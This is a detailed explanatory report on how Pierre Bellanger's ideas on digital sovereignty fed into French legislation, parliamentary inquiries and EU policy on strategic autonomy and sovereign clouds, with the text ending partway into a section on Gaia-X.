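# Pierre Bellanger's influence on French and European digital sovereignty policy

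## What Bellanger argued, and who had said it before

Pierre Bellanger (born 1958) is a French radio and internet entrepreneur who has campaigned since the early 2010s for digital sovereignty (*souveraineté numérique*), the ability of a state or people to make its own decisions about the data, software and networks it depends on. He argues that France gave up this ability without a debate and can recover it by changing the legal status of its citizens' data. French ministers, parliamentary inquiries and the European Union now use much of the same vocabulary. How much of it came from him depends first on what he proposed and what others were already saying at the time.

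Bellanger joined the free radio movement as a biology student in Paris in the late 1970s. Its unlicensed stations helped end the state's monopoly on broadcasting. He founded Skyrock, a national station for young listeners, in the mid-1980s and later added Skyrock.com, a French-language social network. He published *La souveraineté numérique* (Digital Sovereignty) in January 2014. The following year he lectured on the subject at the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale, a state institute for defence studies, which issued the lecture on DVD as *Enjeux et moyens de notre souveraineté numérique* (2015). In 2017 he launched Skred, a secure messaging service.

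Bellanger's companies competed with American platforms. Skyrock.com sought the same young users as Facebook, and Skred is in the same market as WhatsApp. He has complained that French firms are at a disadvantage because foreign rivals can collect more data, and he wants a law to put them on equal terms. He therefore stood to gain from some of his own proposals, which is a reason to check his figures and historical claims against other sources. This does not make his reasoning wrong, and the legal status he wanted for data would also have covered whatever Skyrock.com collected.

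### From shared data to a digital territory

Bellanger's argument starts with economics. On the back cover of the book, he warns that the internet will ruin the middle classes as globalisation ruined the working classes, while jobs, data and tax revenue are lost to companies under American control. He repeated the warning under oath on 16 May 2019 to a Senate committee of inquiry, whose hearings appear in Longuet (2019), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique*. He answered the usual objection, that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, by saying that the jobs can be destroyed in one country and created in another.

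He also told the senators that if an American platform withdraws a French company's application, a Californian court has jurisdiction, and the platform's terms of use matter more than French statutes. As an example, he cited a 2016 case in which the jihadist group Islamic State used the messaging service Telegram to publish a list of French citizens to be killed. By his account, Telegram's owners refused the French state's request to take the list down, and the American app stores refused to withdraw Telegram.

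Bellanger bases his remedy on the claim that people's data are inseparably linked. French law has protected personal data since 1978 on the assumption, as he reads it, that each item describes only the person it came from. In *Comment gagner une guerre perdue*, an article for a French security journal, he compares that picture to a bag of marbles and proposes a ball of wool instead. An appointment describes everyone who attends it. An address book holds the details of friends and relatives, whose own address books extend the links until they cover the whole population. Nobody can separate out one person's share, so the data cannot be divided into private property. Bellanger calls this undivided whole a sovereign common good (*bien commun souverain*). Individuals would keep their rights to correct or erase data or to withdraw consent, but could not exercise them without regard for the other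 people the data describe.

Bellanger's argument that data is shared is persuasive, but treating it as a national common good needs another premise, because the connections between people's data cross borders. A French address book contains Germans and Moroccans. Bellanger supplies the premise in passing when he writes in the article that the common good is rich in information that bears on security and is "therefore" sovereign. The national boundary thus comes from a view about defence, and a reader could accept everything he says about shared data and still prefer a European common good, or none.

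From there he builds a state by analogy. A republic needs a people and a territory, a border, and a common rule. On the network, the linked data of all citizens are the people and the territory at once. Encryption is the border, since it controls who can reach and understand the data, and the keys must be under national control. The operating system, the basic software on which all other programs run, is the common rule and plays the part of a constitution. The article turns this into seven emergency measures:

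- keeping servers, algorithms and data on national or European soil, legally and physically
- placing digital platforms under national law
- recognising citizens' data as a sovereign common good
- general use of free software (software that anyone may inspect and modify) by public bodies
- sovereign encryption for the data of citizens, administrations and companies
- a secure, controlled directory of internet addresses
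- a free and sovereign operating system for networks

Bellanger was not consistent about the last of these. In the 2014 book, he called for a commissariat, a state body that would develop a sovereign operating system. In the article, he proposed basing one on Linux, the free system that volunteers and companies maintain. At the Senate, he asked only for regulation, which has very different costs from building a system. The French would go on using American and Chinese phones, but the manufacturers would have to write French rules into their systems.

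His coinages for this scheme include *résogiciel*, from the French words for network and software, a system that joins networks, software, devices and services under one operator's control, and *dataxe*, a tax that the state would levy where companies collect data. He also describes three cyber-empires. The United States assembled the first by drawing vassals, including Europe, into an open network, and China built the second behind a closed one. Russia is the third, though at the hearing he described it mainly as the power trying to destabilise the American empire. When Longuet asked whether competition law might break up the large American companies, Bellanger said he did not think so and compared them to the old East India companies, hybrid firms with delegated powers and armed forces of their own, which the state occasionally reprimanded or reined in. He granted that the American state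 and its technology companies come into conflict, but he saw an organic link between them and thought that the system as a whole kept growing stronger.

Bellanger argued that France should not answer with a closed network of its own, because an open network always beats a closed one. He proposed "open sovereignty" and agreements between sovereign states. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, would become a data agency. For a German company to do business in France, that agency and its German counterpart would need to agree on common rules for the traffic between them. In the article, he is willing to share the operating system's code with European and African partners, as long as each country keeps its own encryption keys.

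### The arithmetic of networks

Bellanger told the senators that a machine's value is proportional to the square of the number of machines it connects to. In a network of ten, each machine is worth 10², or 100. Adding an eleventh raises that to 11², or 121, so a 10% increase in the size of the network makes each machine worth 21% more.

This misstates the rule he seems to have had in mind. Metcalfe's law, named after the network engineer Robert Metcalfe, holds that the value of the *whole* network grows with the square of its size. When a network grows from 10 machines to 11, its total value rises from 100 to 121, which is indeed 21%, but each machine's share rises from 10 to 11, or 10%. If each machine were worth the square of the network's size, the value of the whole network would rise from 1,000 to 1,331, or 33%. The law is a rule of thumb that treats every connection as equally valuable.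 His broader point still holds, since under Metcalfe's law a large network gains more from each newcomer than a small one does, which helps to explain why latecomers struggle.

His estimate that data is worth 10 to 15% of national output is weaker. He reasoned that firms and administrations lose about that much guarding against uncertainty, for example by printing newspapers of which 40% go unsold. Even if he is right about the waste, data would be worth that much only if it eliminated all the waste at no cost.

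### The objections of 2019

The senators were polite but not entirely convinced. Sylvie Robert objected that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, already protects people. Bellanger had earlier called its consent rules a parody of law because everyone clicks "accept" many times a day without reading, though consent is only one of the law's grounds for using data. He replied to Robert that a company can now predict a person's colon cancer from till receipts, which he said are not personal even though the cancer is. The example shows how revealing ordinary data have become, but it is a poor argument against the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a receipt linked to a customer's name. He made a better point when he doubted that the law could be enforced outside Europe.

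Gérard Longuet, the committee's rapporteur (the senator who drafts its report), pressed Bellanger on freedom. He said people gladly hand over their data because the service is immediate and the risk vague, and asked whether the common good would be compulsory or optional. Bellanger compared it to seat belts, helmets and vaccination. He argued that in a democracy people may harm themselves but not others, and that one person's health data help an insurer set terms for everyone with a similar profile. He never said "compulsory", but his argument implies it, because if data about one person also describe others, that person's consent is not enough. Longuet called the idea a cultural revolution and remarked that the founder of a free radio station was putting a lot of trust in the state. Bellanger answered that some sovereign power always controls the servers, and that he preferred one where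 he had a vote. His answer depends on the state not abusing its hold on the encryption keys, and he offered no safeguard beyond the law.

Patrick Chaize raised the question of how much energy encrypting everything would use. Bellanger conceded that encryption uses energy, but said that bitcoin was the real environmental problem and that computing power doubles every year and would absorb the extra load. Growth in computing power would offset the extra energy use only if the energy needed for each calculation fell quickly enough, and he gave no figures for that.

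A more damaging objection came up on 4 June 2019, when the committee heard two law professors, Pauline Türk and Annie Blandin. Senator Jérôme Bignon reminded them that Bellanger, at the first hearing, had suggested that France could tie data to a territory again. Türk doubted that storing data at home was worth fighting for, since engineers had designed the whole architecture to escape borders. Blandin added that EU law forbids member states from requiring non-personal data to stay on their soil. Both agreed with Bellanger that personal data should not become private property, but they drew a more conventional conclusion, that public authorities should protect people's rights over their data.

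### Who had said it before

Bellanger told the committee that since 1993 he had tirelessly presented to France's elites "the concept of digital sovereignty that I have developed". The French verb, *développer*, can mean to work an idea out or to originate it. The statement is fair in the first sense but false in the second, because others had written about the problem before he did, and his own articles under that heading date from 2011, in the newspaper *Les Échos*, and 2012, in the review *Le Débat*.

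Nocetti (2023), in *Souveraineté numérique*, traces the idea of digital sovereignty in France to the mid-to-late 2000s and international talks on who should govern the internet. Benhamou and Sorbier (2006), in *Sovereignty and Digital Networks*, treated American control of the domain name system, the internet's address book, as a challenge to state sovereignty. Bernard Benhamou had taken part in the talks as a member of the French delegation to the UN summit on the information society, and Laurent Sorbier had advised Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin on the subject, so the concern had reached people close to government at least five years before Bellanger's articles. At a hearing for the Assemblée nationale's *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (2020), the researcher Charles Thibout cited military experts who had warned in 2008 that contracts with American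 technology companies would lead France to lose its national sovereignty.

The demand for digital sovereignty was older and less liberal abroad. Türk told the senators that it originated in China and Russia, which were uneasy about American dominance of the internet. She also cited the American jurist Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which was then about twenty years old. Bellanger's idea of the operating system as a constitution closely resembles it.

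By early 2013 digital sovereignty was already a widely discussed subject. In January, Gomart (2013) asked in *De la diplomatie numérique* whether the web would break apart over questions of sovereignty. In March, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked in the title of a report whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. In September, four months before Bellanger's book came out, the closing speaker at a cyber symposium called on the EU to make digital sovereignty a political objective and to create a formation of its Council for digital affairs (Ministère de la Défense, 2013).

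Other people cite Bellanger's definition of digital sovereignty. Blandin (2016), in *La nouvelle donne numérique externe*, defines it as "control of our destiny on computer networks" and credits the words to him, without saying that he coined the term. Others define it differently. Claire Landais, then head of the government's defence and security secretariat, told the Senate inquiry that it was the capacity to remain master of one's choices, decisions and values in a digitised society, including the state's ability to assess and act on its own in cyberspace. Türk distinguished the sovereignty that states claim from the power that large companies exercise in fact and from the control individuals want over their own data. Bellanger's definition treats the individual's claim as part of the state's, while official texts often keep the two separate.

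Other accounts leave Bellanger out, including Krim's *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* (2023), which tells much the same story of how France wasted its lead, from the Minitel (France's pre-internet online service) to dependence on American cloud companies. The omission suggests that a knowledgeable observer could explain the French debate without him, though it does not prove that he had no influence.

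### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance, including the agency's access to data held by large technology companies. Nocetti dates the rise of digital sovereignty as a concept to that moment. In Gergorin and Gomart (2019), Thomas Gomart says that people had mostly presented the digital world as a means of liberation until then, and that afterwards the general public, not only specialists, saw the power behind it. Bellanger put Snowden first in his list of events that had changed minds.

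Bellanger's own effect is hard to isolate because his book came out seven months after the disclosures. Almost any French measure after January 2014 followed both, and the disclosures alone could explain many such measures. The disclosures also affected policy through court cases he had no part in. Blandin points to the EU's Court of Justice, which in April 2014 struck down a directive on storing communications data, partly because it did not require companies to keep the data inside the Union. In October 2015 the court annulled Safe Harbor, the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had brought over Facebook's transfers.

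### Three grades of evidence

This report grades claims about Bellanger's influence by the strength of the evidence. The strongest grade is a *documented part*, where records of how a measure was made mention him or his book, for instance when a legislator cites him as the reason for an amendment. Next is a *citation*, where an official text quotes him or a committee hears him, but nothing shows that a decision followed. His 2019 appearance before the Senate, taken alone, is a citation. The weakest grade is *resemblance*, where a policy shares his words or aims but no link to him has been found.

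Resemblances to Bellanger's ideas are common, but they do not by themselves prove his influence. In 2019 both Bellanger and Gomart spoke of a "military-digital complex", and either could have taken the phrase from the other, or both could have adapted Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". Türk recommended a European operating system to the same committee that had heard Bellanger ask for a sovereign one, and did not mention him. By May 2026 the French economy minister's official title included digital sovereignty, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), so the term's presence in a law or strategy is very weak evidence of where its drafters got it.

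## From the book to French law and Parliament

Bellanger's clearest influence on French law is Article 29 of the Digital Republic Act (*loi pour une République numérique*) of 7 October 2016. It gave the government three months to report to Parliament on the possibility of creating a commissariat for digital sovereignty, attached to the prime minister's services. Bellanger had called for such a body in his 2014 book. His name appears in the amendment that led to the article and in the study the government then commissioned.

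### The amendment of January 2016

*Amendement n° CL129* (Batho and Grandguillaume, 2016) put the request to the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Delphine Batho was a Socialist deputy and former environment minister. The proposed commissariat would help uphold national sovereignty in cyberspace, along with the rights and freedoms that the Republic protects. The government's report was also to explain how the commissariat would set up a sovereign operating system and protocols for encrypting data.

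The two deputies' reasons included the war on terrorism, two months after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which they took as proof that companies were exploiting citizens' data illegally. They presented their proposal as a continuation of Bellanger's book and quoted his definition of digital sovereignty, misspelling his name as "Belanger". This is written evidence that Bellanger played a part, though the attacks and the court case would have put pressure on deputies without him.

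The opposition's own version, *Amendement n° CL116* (Martin-Lalande, Daubresse and colleagues, 2016), asked for a report on a commissariat that would exist solely to create a sovereign operating system for everyone to use. The fourteen signatories called that system the key to sovereignty and wrote that Bellanger had demonstrated in his "enlightening" work how it would let the state apply its laws on the networks again. Bellanger had therefore persuaded deputies on both sides of the chamber, and the opposition followed him more closely than Batho did on the operating system.

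A request for a report is a weak measure, but deputies had little choice. In the committee's debate on 13 January, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2016), Batho explained that she had first tried to let the government create the commissariat by ordinance, a decree with the force of law. The Assembly had ruled this inadmissible because only the government may ask for that power. Patrice Martin-Lalande added that Article 40 of the constitution, which stops members of Parliament from adding to public spending, ruled out the other options.

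Luc Belot, the committee's rapporteur, objected that the committee had a rule against asking the government for reports. Axelle Lemaire, the secretary of state for digital affairs, asked whether she might break the rule, since the chairman who enforced it was away. She backed the study and said she had believed since taking office that digital sovereignty needed work across all ministries. But she thought a sovereign operating system would be ineffective, and she said that technology could not be the only answer.

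Anne-Yvonne Le Dain, another deputy, would have accepted a study of digital sovereignty but disliked the mention of a new administration. She warned against a digital Maginot Line, a reference to the border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. But in the 2014–15 session she had co-written a parliamentary report that recommended digital autonomy as a way to preserve French sovereignty. Longuet summarises that report in an annex to his own. The committee adopted Batho's amendment, and Martin-Lalande withdrew his.

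Bellanger's other ideas did worse at the same sitting. Martin-Lalande asked for a report on giving data the status of "sovereign common goods", Bellanger's own term, and illustrated the idea, as Bellanger does, with an address book. Lemaire answered that the phrase confused the commons with sovereignty over personal data. The government wanted people to control how others use their data without owning it, because an owner can sell it. Bellanger also rejected private ownership, so the disagreement was about whether the nation should hold the data jointly. Batho argued for an "indivisible" common and denied that this meant state ownership. Martin-Lalande withdrew the request after Belot suggested that his group take it to the committee's leadership.

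The committee also rejected two amendments by Batho. The first would have applied French data protection law to the personal data of all French citizens, wherever a company processed it. The second would have required companies that make money from such data to have their legal and tax residence in France. Both resemble Bellanger's demand that platforms come under national law. On the first, Belot replied that France could act only at European level or above, and Lemaire pointed out that the coming EU regulation would apply by territory, not nationality.

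Batho did win a clause encouraging public bodies to use free software. This is also one of Bellanger's seven measures, but most of the credit for the clause belongs to others. A government circular had supported free software since September 2012, and the deputy Isabelle Attard told the committee that giving it priority had been the most popular proposal in the public consultation on the bill.

The full Assembly kept the commissariat clause later in January, with the operating system still in it. Many technically minded readers found it funny. The free-software site LinuxFr covered it in a collective article, *Un système d'exploitation français pour la souveraineté numérique* (2016), and filed it under humour. More seriously, the network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer doubted that the education ministry, which had just signed a partnership with Microsoft, would use a system that Microsoft's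 applications were unlikely to support. He also doubted that the state could manage a project of this size, because it had already lost money on a "sovereign cloud" and its military payroll system, Louvois, had failed.

By October, the text no longer mentioned the operating system or the encryption protocols. Article 29 covered only the resources and organisation a commissariat would need, which was the position Lemaire had taken in committee. This removed the task for which Bellanger had wanted the commissariat.

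### The study of March 2017

Two senior state engineers, Jean Cueugniet and Philippe Louviau, wrote the study for the economy and finance minister. It is dated March 2017, two months after the legal deadline, and Longuet reprinted it in full as the third annex to his Senate report. The engineers quote a passage in which Bellanger writes that the French are not masters of their own networks, because others set the rules there and French law is not recognised. They then set out to examine how far this is true. Bellanger's book is listed first in their bibliography.

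Cueugniet and Louviau's list of interviews is stronger evidence still. It opens with the parliamentarians and other people they describe as being behind the amendment ("à l'origine de l'amendement"): Batho, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly and Bellanger, who came with Jean-Luc Archambault, the president of the firm Lysios. Bernard Benhamou, who had written about the problem years before Bellanger, appears much further down, among the associations. Two officials with no evident reason to flatter Bellanger thus counted him among the originators of a clause in a French statute. They did not record who drafted it or who first approached whom, and they credited Snowden's disclosures, rather than Bellanger, with making the political class fully aware of the risks.

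The engineers accepted much of Bellanger's diagnosis. They agreed that France and Europe had fallen behind, that foreign platforms were taking data and profits, and that app stores took a 30% commission on sales. But they disagreed with him about the remedy, and they considered the state's own systems separately from the wider economy.

The engineers saw no need for a new body for the state's own systems. Existing services, several of them under the prime minister, could carry out a policy of sovereignty if ministers wanted one. Secrecy law already covered classified information, and companies and agencies vital to the nation already had to meet security rules. The prime minister had known about the education ministry's choice of Microsoft Office, so a commissariat would have added no new information. The engineers wrote that the state bought American routers from Cisco and Juniper because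 there was nothing else on the market. That overstates the case, since they list Nokia among the suppliers elsewhere in the study, but they were right that the shortage of manufacturers is an industrial problem that another office in Paris would not solve.

They called a sovereign operating system illusory outside the most sensitive parts of the state. Their main example was Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which after eight years had about 20% of searches in the United States and had taken little of Google's share in Europe. They argued that if Microsoft could not displace an established rival, few others could hope to. Their passing remark that Samsung had given up its own phone operating system for Google's Android is a closer comparison than a search engine.

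The best evidence in Cueugniet and Louviau comes from systems the state had already built. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had a secure Linux-based system called CLIP, which administrations had used since 2009. It had only a few hundred users, so the agency struggled to make it economically viable. SecDroid, a hardened version of Android developed by about ten full-time staff, was much more widely used. Some 10,000 police officers and gendarmes carried devices that ran it, and the interior ministry was aiming for 70,000 by the end of 2017. The state could therefore secure a foreign system cheaply for people whose equipment it chose. But it had found few users for a separate system, even within its own departments, whereas Bellanger's book had proposed one for the whole country.

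For the wider economy, the engineers compared eight arrangements, from leaving matters with a junior minister to merging several agencies into one large directorate. They rejected the merger because it might cause two years of disruption. The commissariat Batho had described, a public establishment with its own budget, could have invested directly in young companies. But the engineers expected the ministries to defend their territory, and much of everyone's energy to go into power struggles.

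Cueugniet and Louviau rejected the comparison with France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, which was the obvious precedent for a state body with a technological mission. They thought the CEA differed because it had a well-defined subject, nuclear power, that it could really control. Every ministry, company and household uses digital technology, and much of it depends on decisions made abroad, so no single body could be the state's sole representative on it. This argument is strong against a commissariat for everything digital, but weaker against one that only had to produce an operating system. The narrower body is closer to what Bellanger had first proposed, but by then Parliament had removed the operating system from the text.

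They were willing to consider a team of about a dozen senior experts under a leader trusted by the prime minister or president. It would direct money to existing services and negotiate in Brussels. They attached conditions, above all a strong political commitment, without which a new body would only add bureaucracy, and they admitted that no option clearly stood out. They renamed the team a general commissariat for digital *transformation* and gave it the job of helping French companies grow. One of their targets was to raise venture capital from €2 billion to €8 billion a year.

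The engineers saw no case for a national commissariat if Europe took the lead. They argued that taxation, public purchasing and the movement of data depended largely on EU rules, and that a start-up needed a home market of half a billion people. France would need only a temporary team of negotiators. The engineers conceded that this would require willing partners and probably a new treaty.

They interpreted the proposed commissariat as a body for the state's own systems, although the amendment also mentioned citizens' rights and freedoms, and Bellanger's main concern was the population's data. They left that data to the CNIL, which the government could not put under a new structure because it was independent. As a result, they did not consider whether data should have a different legal status. They finished shortly before the presidential election of spring 2017, and no commissariat followed.

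### The Senate inquiry of 2019

The Senate set up its committee of inquiry on 9 April 2019, at the request of the centre-right group Les Républicains. Its members and officers heard 63 people, 39 of them under oath, and Bellanger was the first witness. Longuet presented the conclusions on 1 October. On most of the points Bellanger raised, the senators shared his concern but chose a different solution.

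| Subject | Bellanger | The Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Keep servers, algorithms and data on national or European soil | Compulsory storage in France is an imperfect solution, though public security can justify it; encourage hosts that foreign laws cannot reach |
| Operating system | Build a sovereign one (2014); make foreign manufacturers write in French rules (2019) | Secure the products that sensitive sectors use; do not start from nothing in markets that others dominate |
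| State body | A commissariat; the CNIL to become a data agency | A forum lasting two years; more resources for existing regulators and no single new one |
| Personal data | A common good, which limits what individuals may do with their share | Return control to each individual, through the right to move data between services |
| Taxation | A *dataxe* where companies collect data | An international agreement to tax digital companies where consumption takes place |

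The senators found that French policy was scattered across ministries and lacked a common direction, a problem that a commissariat was supposed to solve. They proposed turning the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council, into a temporary forum that would include local authorities, researchers and industry. Its work would lead to a law on digital sovereignty every three years, modelled on the multi-year military spending laws. Priorities would include undersea cables, data centres and fibre networks, and Parliament would monitor the results. The senators wanted the government to have to account for its choices regularly, while Bellanger wanted a body with its own technical mission.

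The committee came closest to Bellanger's views on two questions of regulation. Like him, it doubted that breaking up the large American companies would be enough, although it had far more faith in stronger competition law. It also recommended studying device neutrality rules, which would limit phone makers' power over what their customers can install. Bellanger had complained about this power at his hearing, but his own proposal went further and would have put French law inside the operating system.

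The committee's definition of digital sovereignty comes more from the defence establishment than from Bellanger. In the foreword, Longuet divides it into two capacities. The first is to assess, decide and act autonomously in cyberspace, which he equates with cyberdefence. The second is to keep or restore control over digital tools, so that France can master its data, networks and communications. The first closely follows the definition that Claire Landais of the defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) had given the committee. The second would also fit Bellanger's views, but it concerns tools, and the definition leaves out his idea, which Batho had quoted in 2016, that the Republic itself should extend into the networks.

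Longuet names Bellanger in neither the foreword nor the main recommendations. The report describes American technology firms as the new colonial companies of the digital world, a metaphor Longuet attributes to Morin-Desailly, whose report on Europe as a digital colony came out in 2013, before Bellanger's book. A reader could easily credit Bellanger by mistake, because the metaphor resembles his comparison with the East India companies. The inquiry cites Bellanger, but this does not show that he influenced its conclusions, which have other identifiable sources or depart from his.

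### After 2019

Digital sovereignty then became a regular subject of parliamentary work and government organisation. The deputy Philippe Latombe delivered the Assemblée nationale's own report on it in 2021. A study for a sovereignty observatory followed in 2025, and in July 2026 another Assembly inquiry reported on the country's digital dependence after 45 hearings with 112 people. All of these take up Bellanger's subject, but there is no known link between him and their conclusions.

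Ministerial titles changed in a similar way. In 2017, Cueugniet and Louviau addressed their study to a minister of "the economy and finance". By 2023, an Assemblée nationale record gives the title as minister of the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty". Pairing digital sovereignty with industry is closer to the two engineers' argument that it was now inseparable from economic sovereignty than to Bellanger's constitutional language. The new title also kept the subject at the economy ministry, although the engineers had warned that a junior minister there would have little authority over other departments, and Bellanger had wanted a body under the prime minister.

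The 2026 inquiry matters more as a test of the advice the government received in 2017. According to a summary in Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, the deputies found that ministries generally depended on three American suppliers: Microsoft for operating systems and office software, Oracle for databases, and VMware for software that lets one machine do the work of several. The summary's headline describes France as "vassalised". Bellanger had used the word of Europe in 2019, but it is common in this debate.

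Cueugniet and Louviau had said that existing services could handle the state's own systems if ministers had the will. Nine years later the dependence remained, so either ministers lacked the will or the services were weaker than the two men had thought. Bellanger could fairly say that his warning had held up. It is less certain that his commissariat would have changed the outcome, because it would have faced the same ministries, suppliers and shortage of users that had kept CLIP to a few hundred desks.

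## European strategic autonomy and the sovereign clouds

The European Union's case for relying less on American technology draws heavily on *strategic autonomy*, the capacity to assess, decide and act without depending on another power. The term comes from French defence policy and is older than Bellanger's campaign. The best-known attempt to apply it to data is the sovereign cloud, remote computing and storage meant to be beyond the reach of foreign law or control. Bellanger shared this aim, but told the Senate in 2019 that the national cloud was "incantatoire", an incantation.

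### A term from defence policy

France built its nuclear force in the 1960s because Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its cities to defend Europe. Such a force deters only if the president can judge a threat using French intelligence, decide alone, and use weapons that no ally can disable. The 1994 defence white paper used the term strategic autonomy, and later ones referred to autonomy of assessment, decision and action.

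The same formula was then applied to computer networks. Claire Landais told the senators that it was the theme of the government's 2018 cyberdefence review. The Cour des comptes, the French court of auditors, repeats the wording almost exactly in *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025). Bellanger told the senators that the military had given him a good hearing, but the defence establishment already had the formula and did not need to take it from him.

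The European Union also took up strategic autonomy through defence. France and Britain agreed at Saint-Malo in 1998 that the Union needed a capacity for autonomous military action. EU leaders applied the term "strategic autonomy" to the defence industry in December 2013, and the Union's 2016 foreign policy strategy made it a general aim.

Emmanuel Macron extended the argument to technology in a speech at the Sorbonne on 26 September 2017. He listed digital technology as the fifth of six keys to European sovereignty. He called for Europe to create an agency for breakthrough innovation and to tax and regulate the large platforms. He did not mention Bellanger, a sovereign operating system or a common legal status for data.

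In her July 2019 programme for the Commission presidency, Ursula von der Leyen conceded that it might be too late to copy the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest clouds, but she thought Europe could still achieve "technological sovereignty" in some critical areas. In its digital strategy of February 2020, the Commission based that sovereignty on secure data infrastructure and networks, and said it was not directed against anyone. In October 2020 the national leaders made strategic autonomy within an open economy a key objective of the Union. None of these texts names Bellanger.

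The vocabulary had changed little by 18 November 2025, when Macron told a Franco-German summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin that Europe refused to be a vassal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) quotes the Commission's research centre, which defines digital sovereignty as "strategic independence in the digital domain" combined with openness to global networks. This is close to the "open sovereignty" that Bellanger proposed in 2019. But it is at least as close to "open strategic autonomy", the Commission's own phrase for its trade policy since 2020, so the resemblance does not show that Bellanger influenced the definition.

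Bellanger also differs from the Brussels texts on who should be sovereign, because his scheme starts from the nation rather than the Union. He told the senators that Europe had very little to do with sovereignty, since its role was to make laws and administer. He compared it to a house of cards started from the top, without foundations.

### Thierry Breton

Thierry Breton is the most plausible link between Bellanger and European policy. A former economy minister, he ran the French computer services company Atos and testified to the Senate inquiry twelve days after Bellanger. By the end of that year he was a European commissioner.

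The only influence on record between the two men is Breton's on Bellanger. Bellanger told the senators that nothing prevented France from forming alliances, and credited Breton with the idea of a "Schengen des données", a data version of the area in which Europeans travel without border checks. The business magazine EcoRéseau reported that Breton had defended a Schengen for personal data in late August 2013, soon after the Snowden disclosures and about five months before Bellanger's book came out. Breton's reasons were security and the chance to build up European champions.

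Breton also had far better access to decision-makers. Innovation Principles' *SAP Joins Atos to Target State Cloud* (2014), a repost of a Bloomberg report, lists him on the European Cloud Partnership, a committee that advised the Commission. Jim Hagemann Snabe, co-head of the German software company SAP, and Amazon's chief technology officer were also members. According to TechRadar's *SAP and Atos team up for EU cloud standards*, SAP and Atos wanted labels to identify secure services, and Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy, backed them. The European Commission's *Readout Juncker Breton meetings in 2015 and 2016* (2019) records that Breton presented Atos's European cloud project to the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, on 16 February 2015.

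Kroes was open to the argument before Bellanger's book appeared. In *Statement by Vice President Neelie Kroes* (2013), she warned that worries about cloud security could lead European policymakers to put security guarantees ahead of open markets, and said that privacy-focused companies should take advantage of the moment.

At the Senate, Breton said that he and Snabe had promoted "European sovereignty over data" to the Commission. They wanted a single space where Europeans' data could be stored and processed on European soil under European rules. Like Bellanger, he complained that people accept terms of use without reading them, and he described the digital world as a space that public authorities had to organise. But he did not mention Bellanger, and he had written about these questions decades earlier. He reminded the senators of his 1984 novel about cyberwar and a 1990 book on information.

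The two men's proposals also differed on who should own data and how freely it should move within Europe. Breton asked how to establish who owns each piece of information, and compared the answer to a land register. He thought health data should be off limits, but that people might sell other data at graded prices. Bellanger rejects private ownership of data altogether. Breton also wanted industrial data to flow freely across Europe so that companies could train algorithms on a pool as large as those in America and China. Bellanger's national encryption keys would restore the internal borders that a Schengen area removes.

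Breton had a commercial interest, since his company, Atos, was by his own description the leading European cloud operator. He had resigned from it by early November 2019, when he was France's candidate for commissioner, according to Agence Europe's *Company Atos is allegedly involved in United Kingdom's misuse of data* (2019). He held the internal market portfolio from December 2019 to September 2024. The Commission's data strategy of February 2020 proposed a single European market for data, much as he had described it to the senators. But von der Leyen had adopted "technological sovereignty" before he was a candidate, and no known evidence connects Bellanger with Breton's work in Brussels.

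### How a sovereign cloud is meant to work

A cloud customer rents computing power and storage on someone else's machines. In 2021, a French provider told an Assemblée nationale committee that such a service is sovereign if the data are stored and operated in France, they are not moved to other servers without explanation, the contract is under French law, and no law from outside Europe applies to the provider.

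Data location is the easiest condition to meet and gives the least protection by itself. According to a French Senate report, three American instruments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and the Cloud Act, allow American authorities to demand customer data that a provider holds, even if the data are outside the United States. They can therefore demand data stored in a data centre near Paris if an American company controls it. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a Senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, although he said this had never happened.

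For this reason, stricter schemes also restrict who may own the operator. Another safeguard is encryption with keys that only the customer holds, so that a provider under a court order can hand over only unreadable data. This works well for storage, but a machine normally has to decrypt data to run a program on them, which puts the key or the readable data on the provider's equipment. Bellanger's idea of encryption as a border has the same limit.

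Encryption keys also don't keep a service running. Theatrum Belli reports that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to numerous online services and could no longer pay by card after the United States sanctioned him on 20 August 2025. The court has since begun moving to OpenDesk, a German open-source office suite. Guillou's case involved personal accounts rather than a government's servers, but American companies would also have to obey sanctions against an institution.

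### Cloudwatt and Numergy

France's first attempt at a sovereign cloud began the year before Bellanger's first article on digital sovereignty. In January 2010 Prime Minister François Fillon described North American dominance of the cloud as a question of sovereignty and promised to fund cloud computing from a large state investment programme. The original industrial partners fell out, and in 2012 the state backed two competing companies: Cloudwatt, with the telephone operator Orange and the defence group Thales, and Numergy, with the operator SFR and the computer maker Bull. The state committed €75 million to each company in return for a third of its shares.

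Both companies existed more than a year before *La souveraineté numérique* came out. Bellanger's articles could have reached someone involved in the final arrangements, but the decision to pay for a national cloud came earlier.

Neither Cloudwatt nor Numergy found enough customers. They split a small market and started six years after Amazon, and the state had invested without committing its ministries to buy their services. Orange took full control of Cloudwatt in 2015 and closed it in early 2020, while SFR absorbed Numergy. In the hearings that Longuet published, Senator Franck Montaugé, the committee's chairman, said people who used the term "sovereign cloud" mostly failed to define it clearly.

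### Gaia-X

Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, announced Gaia-X in October 2019. In June 2020, he and his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, presented it alongside 22 founding organisations, including Atos, SAP, Siemens and the French hosting companies OVHcloud and Scaleway.

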